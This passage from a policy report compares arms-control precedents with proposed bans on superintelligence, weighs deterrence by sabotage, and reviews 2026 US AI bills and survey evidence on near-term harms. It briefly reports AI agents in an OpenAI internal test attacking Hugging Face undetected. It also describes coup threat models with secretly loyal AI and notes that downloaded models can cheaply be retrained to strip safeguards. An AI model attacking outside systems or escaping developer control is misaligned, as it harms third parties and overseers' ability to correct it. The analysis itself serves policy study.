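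The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The convention shows that rivals will admit inspectors and destroy weapons they already own. But chemical weapons added little to the power of countries with nuclear arsenals. If winning were worth 1 in the game instead of 10, a state would do best to stop when its rival stops, at any risk above about 1%. Governments that expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power face a much greater temptation to keep developing it.

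A closer match may be the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. Each feared that a working shield would let the other attack without risking retaliation, so both gave up a possible decisive advantage, and they used satellites to check on each other. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles lasted about as long. Both are good evidence that rivals can restrain themselves, though counting launchers from space is much easier than identifying a training method.

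The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is one of the most successful treaties ever made. About two dozen countries signed it at first, and it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. Lord Clement-Jones cited the treaty but wrongly said that every country signed it within two years. Like superintelligence, the chemicals endangered people everywhere, whoever released them. But scientists had already measured the damage, and industry could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost. *Keep the Future Human* suggests that specialised AI tools could be a comparable substitute for superintelligence. This is plausible for medicine or science, but less so for governments that want military dominance.

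### Restraint in research

Countries have also kept scientists from cloning human babies, which they might have been able to do. Many countries outlawed it after the 1997 announcement of the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and nobody is known to have done it. This happened without a worldwide treaty. UN negotiations broke down over whether to also ban cloning human embryos for research, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34.

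The dispute over human cloning closely resembles the one over precursors to superintelligence. Nearly everyone opposed cloning a person, but governments disagreed about useful research that might lead to it. There was little demand for human cloning, though. Cloning often failed in animals, few people wanted a cloned child, and nobody expected cloning to help win a war. AI companies have customers for every improvement on the way to superintelligence, so disapproval alone would restrain them less than it restrained cloning researchers.

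Lord Hunt preferred the example of Mary Warnock's committee, which proposed in 1984 that scientists experiment on human embryos for no more than 14 days. Scientists could then keep embryos alive for only two days, so the rule didn't stop any work they were able to do, and it held for decades. By 2016 researchers could grow embryos for nearly two weeks, and in 2021 the leading international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket ban on going further. The example supports setting a limit early, before anyone has a stake in crossing it. For superintelligence, much of that opportunity has passed, since companies are investing heavily to reach it. Regulators also have no measure of how close a model is to superintelligence that is as clear as a count of days.

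### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage through AI. A threatened power would first spy on the rival's project, then sabotage its training runs, and if necessary attack its data centres. Knowing this, neither side would try to reach superintelligence alone. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists between the great powers.

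The threat of sabotage has an advantage over an agreement, because it can restrain a government that thinks misalignment is unlikely. In the game, a government that puts the risk at 5% would cheat on a halt, because racing alone is worth 4.5 to it. If having its project wrecked were worth −3, it would no longer gain by racing once sabotage had more than a 60% chance of success.

Critics doubt that the threat would be as reliable as nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the response would destroy the attacker. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, have argued that a state might not know when its rival was close to superintelligence, or be confident that sabotage would stop it. Progress can come from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect, and a cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks. A state that waited for certainty might act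 too late, but if it acted on suspicion, it might bomb a data centre used only for ordinary work.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to reduce these dangers by making clear in advance how they would escalate and by building large data centres away from cities. But the threat of attack might instead lead governments to hide their data centres, bury them or scatter them among civilian sites, which would weaken the deterrent and make any future agreement harder to verify. A strike on a nuclear-armed country could also start a war that killed millions, even if the project would never have produced superintelligence.

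Deterrence also does little about a danger that both sides underestimate. If each allowed the other to advance as long as neither gained a lead, they could reach superintelligence together and lose control of it. To prevent this, they would have to agree on how far either could advance. MIRI's draft backs such agreed limits with the threat of force.

Sabotage and agreement both require a government to know what its rival is doing. A government that relies on sabotage learns this from spies, and its rival will try to hide it. Under an agreement, a government that preferred a joint halt to a race would have a reason to let its rival see enough to be reassured.

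## Whether a ban neglects nearer dangers

Critics of a ban accuse its supporters of neglecting nearer dangers, because AI already causes harm and governments are far from agreeing to stop superintelligence. The accusation combines three charges, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

The most common charge is that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harm AI does now. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made this case in Scientific American in 2023, citing wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. According to the summary in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), Hanna and Bender also argued that speculation about future AI suits the technology companies, which would rather discuss an imaginary machine than a lawsuit over a current product.

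Critics also object that a ban on superintelligence would do nothing about the AI systems people already use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They also argue that most harm depends on how people use a model. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so the better defence is often the recipient's email filter. They want governments to help society withstand many kinds of harm, and they fear that restricting who may build AI would leave a few organisations in control of it.

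The last charge is that early transformative AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone builds the superintelligence that a ban would cover. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes one way this could happen. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. A leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only him, or the head of an AI company could train models with a secret loyalty. An AI soldier would only have to be about as good as a human one. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI already posed serious risks to computer security, that biological risks might soon follow, and that AI acting on its own might become a serious danger not long after that.

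### Whether talk of superintelligence crowds out other worries

In three online survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity distract people from its immediate harms. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each outcome would matter.

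Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
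| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Only the two results in the top row and the +0.18 below them remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The headlines made people think AI was more able to cause an existential catastrophe, and there is no consistent sign that they made people worry less about anything else. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they read.

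The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and Study 3 didn't reproduce it. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the headlines may have had a different effect in Britain.

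The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also raise all their ratings at once, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a congressional committee has time for only a few hearings. The data support little more than what Hoes told the University of Zurich, that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

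The results come from a survey of the public, so they are even weaker evidence about how funders behave. A foundation with a fixed budget that starts paying for alignment research has to cut something else, possibly research into biased algorithms. If new donors provide the money, no other research has to be cut. Grant records could show which happens more often.

In a later study, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't held the public's attention for long or led to sustained action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more than warnings of extinction did. Several of them work for organisations that run or study public campaigns, so they were mainly asking which messages work. If they are right, campaigners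 for a ban have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

Some critics go further and want people to stop discussing extinction until the present problems are under control. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in Nature that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". The usual rule in risk management is that the worse an accident would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Under that rule, an editor who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction still needs to say how unlikely it is.

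### What a ban would leave untouched

Scher and colleagues answer that a halt would also help with many nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and police-state surveillance, because most of these come from AI becoming a more capable tool, and a halt would stop it from improving much. That is a good answer for harms that grow with capability, such as help with designing a pathogen.

A ban on superintelligence would not address harms that need little capability. A program that rejects job applicants because of their race, or a face-recognition system that sends police to the wrong house, needs far less computing than even the lower threshold in MIRI's draft agreement. By design, the draft does not restrict such programs. It would not make these harms worse, but it would not help the people who face them today.

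A ban would only partly address unemployment. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that businesses take years to adopt a new tool, most of the job losses from today's models are still to come. A halt that left those models running would not prevent these losses, but it would prevent the further losses that stronger models would cause and give governments more time to prepare. Amodei proposes wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and workers would need measures like these with or without a ban.

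Models that people have already downloaded are the largest gap in a ban. Anyone with a copy of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B can keep it on a hard drive even if the law forbids it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Training a model with 100 billion weights on another billion word fragments would be more than enough to do this, and takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could finish in about a day, and the run would be too small to need approval under MIRI's draft. The American bill and Miotti's treaty would forbid people to possess many of these models, but police can't search every hard drive.

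Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works better here, because people can protect the likely targets without finding the copies. Software companies can fix security flaws, and firms that make DNA to order can check what their customers request. A halt would make this easier, since defenders could prepare for today's models without facing much stronger ones every few months.

Their approach is weaker against AI that escapes its developer. They expect market pressure to help control AI, because a business loses money if it relies on AI that makes too many mistakes. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, so no customer could have rejected the product. OpenAI worked out what the agents had done only after the attack ended, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Preventing such failures takes rules about how companies build and test AI, as well as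 how people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose all such rules. In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides supported more transparency and auditing at AI companies, but they disagreed about how soon AI would become powerful enough to justify anything more drastic.

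### Catastrophe before superintelligence

How well a proposal deals with catastrophes that could come before superintelligence depends on how advanced an AI must be before the proposal restricts it. The Statement on Superintelligence does badly, because a company could comply fully and still build an AI that helps terrorists make a new virus. MIRI's draft does much better, because its low training limit would rule out the next few generations of models, the ones Amodei fears most. The precursor lists in the American and British bills also apply well below the level of superintelligence.

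Even the strictest of these limits would come too late to stop some models from being built. Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep running models like it. Inspectors would mainly look for forbidden training, so the company and the police would still be responsible for stopping a customer from using a permitted model to attack a bank.

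Coups are a particular problem for bans written with rogue AI in mind. The British draft's rules on precursor skills don't cover an AI that hacks only on a general's orders, because it isn't acting independently. The draft's main definition covers obedient AI, but a prime minister who already commands the security forces wouldn't need a system able to overcome them. The American bill does better because it bans any system able to hack into computers, whoever gives the orders.

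Davidson and his colleagues describe how a few insiders could keep a model far better than everyone else's and use it to take power. A halt would help with this danger by preventing anyone from training such a model. It would do little to stop a leader from filling the army with machines that obey only him, if existing AI is good enough to run them. Governments could also adopt safeguards that don't require a ban. Davidson and his colleagues recommend checking models for secret loyalties and buying military AI from several independent suppliers, and Amodei wants courts and legislatures to oversee fully autonomous weapons.

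A ban also has to take effect before the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, and MIRI's staged plan could take years to reach a halt. Someone who expects a disaster within two years needs measures that work sooner. Amodei would start by regulating AI like cars, aircraft and medicines. Outside testers would check the largest models for four dangers (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three), and the government could block a model that failed. He accepts that AI may later need controls more like those on nuclear material, but doesn't want us to "get ahead of ourselves".

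This is reasonable if there is warning before the next stage. It also suits Anthropic, which could go on training models under his rules. If AI capabilities are growing as fast as METR estimates, a government that waits until it needs the stricter controls may not have time to write them.

### Bills aimed at current models

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI that don't ban superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

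| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
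| Can officials limit how fast AI improves? | No | No | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The attack on Hugging Face involved AI that OpenAI hadn't released, so a rule that applies only when a company wants to release a model, like the approval in the MONITOR Act, would not by itself have prevented it. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models both before release and before a company uses them internally. It would also make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties by accident, so Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI without showing that anyone intended the attack.

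The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what supporters of a ban want. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that officials could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research, the step MIRI most wants to prevent before superintelligence itself. But the bill would only permit this, so an administration that opposed limits on AI could leave the powers unused.

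Most of the bill's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order a dangerous model halted almost at once. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, a training run with the same computing power would by then achieve as much as one with about fifteen times that power today. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This power would help with a model whose danger was already obvious, but much less with one that behaved well until it was too late.

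The three bills would do little about the harms Hanna and Bender had in mind. The bills regulate the most advanced models, and a biased hiring program usually isn't one. Officials also couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The criticism that a ban ignores current harms therefore applies nearly as well to these bills, even though they deal with existing AI.

### Whether the two agendas compete

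The clearest conflict in 2026 was over state laws. Many of the American laws that now protect people from AI are state laws, and some members of Congress offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding them, which lawyers call preemption. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal plan for advanced AI so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

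At least one group worried about catastrophe refused that bargain. ArcaMax quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as praising the draft's attention to loss of control but opposing preemption. He argued that states had already done far more to protect children and consumers than the draft would. He may have overstated the threat to those laws. According to *US Federal*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm DLA Piper, state rules on companion chatbots would have survived, and laws on the developers of advanced models were most at risk. If so, the draft threatened existing rules about catastrophic risk more than rules about everyday harm.

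The sponsors then narrowed the preemption and eventually dropped it. The FRONTIER Act that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for advanced models, but would generally have left states free to regulate how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte hasn't formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Protecting state laws may therefore have lost the bill some Republican support. But Maloy, a Republican from Utah, backs the SAFE AI Act partly because it leaves room for her state's own rules.

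People from both camps have also campaigned together. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits and protection for state laws. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm signed, as did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, signed as an individual. The consumer groups signed a letter that warned of "plausibly existential risks" and in return got help defending state laws. A critic like Hanna could reasonably call that exchange unequal, because the letter mentioned safety rules for children's chatbots only as something else that deserved attention.

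Some legislators work on both kinds of danger. In June 2026, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) published a bill that would require yearly child-safety audits and a plan for helping children at risk of suicide. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had heard about the "existential threat to humankind" for years, and compared rogue AI agents with social media, which Congress had also failed to regulate. He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell outlined a plan to address "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" together (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

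The sponsors of the American ban also cite present dangers. Common Dreams reports that Casar led dozens of lawmakers in August in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security failures, and said in September that the companies had not answered most of his questions. He and Sanders then cited the security failures in arguing for a ban on superintelligence. On the day they announced their bill, two other members of Congress responded to the same incidents by introducing the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

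It is harder to tell whether bills about catastrophe take up time that Congress would otherwise spend on everyday harms. Legislators were proposing bills on those harms. In February, Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks AI bills, listed one from a Democrat and a Republican that would forbid using AI to impersonate someone for fraud. Its status was "introduced", the same as that of the Sanders and Casar ban. A bill against fraud with sponsors from both parties should be much easier to pass than a ban on superintelligence. Its sponsors had introduced it months before the ban was on the agenda, so competition from the ban can't explain why it hadn't passed by then.
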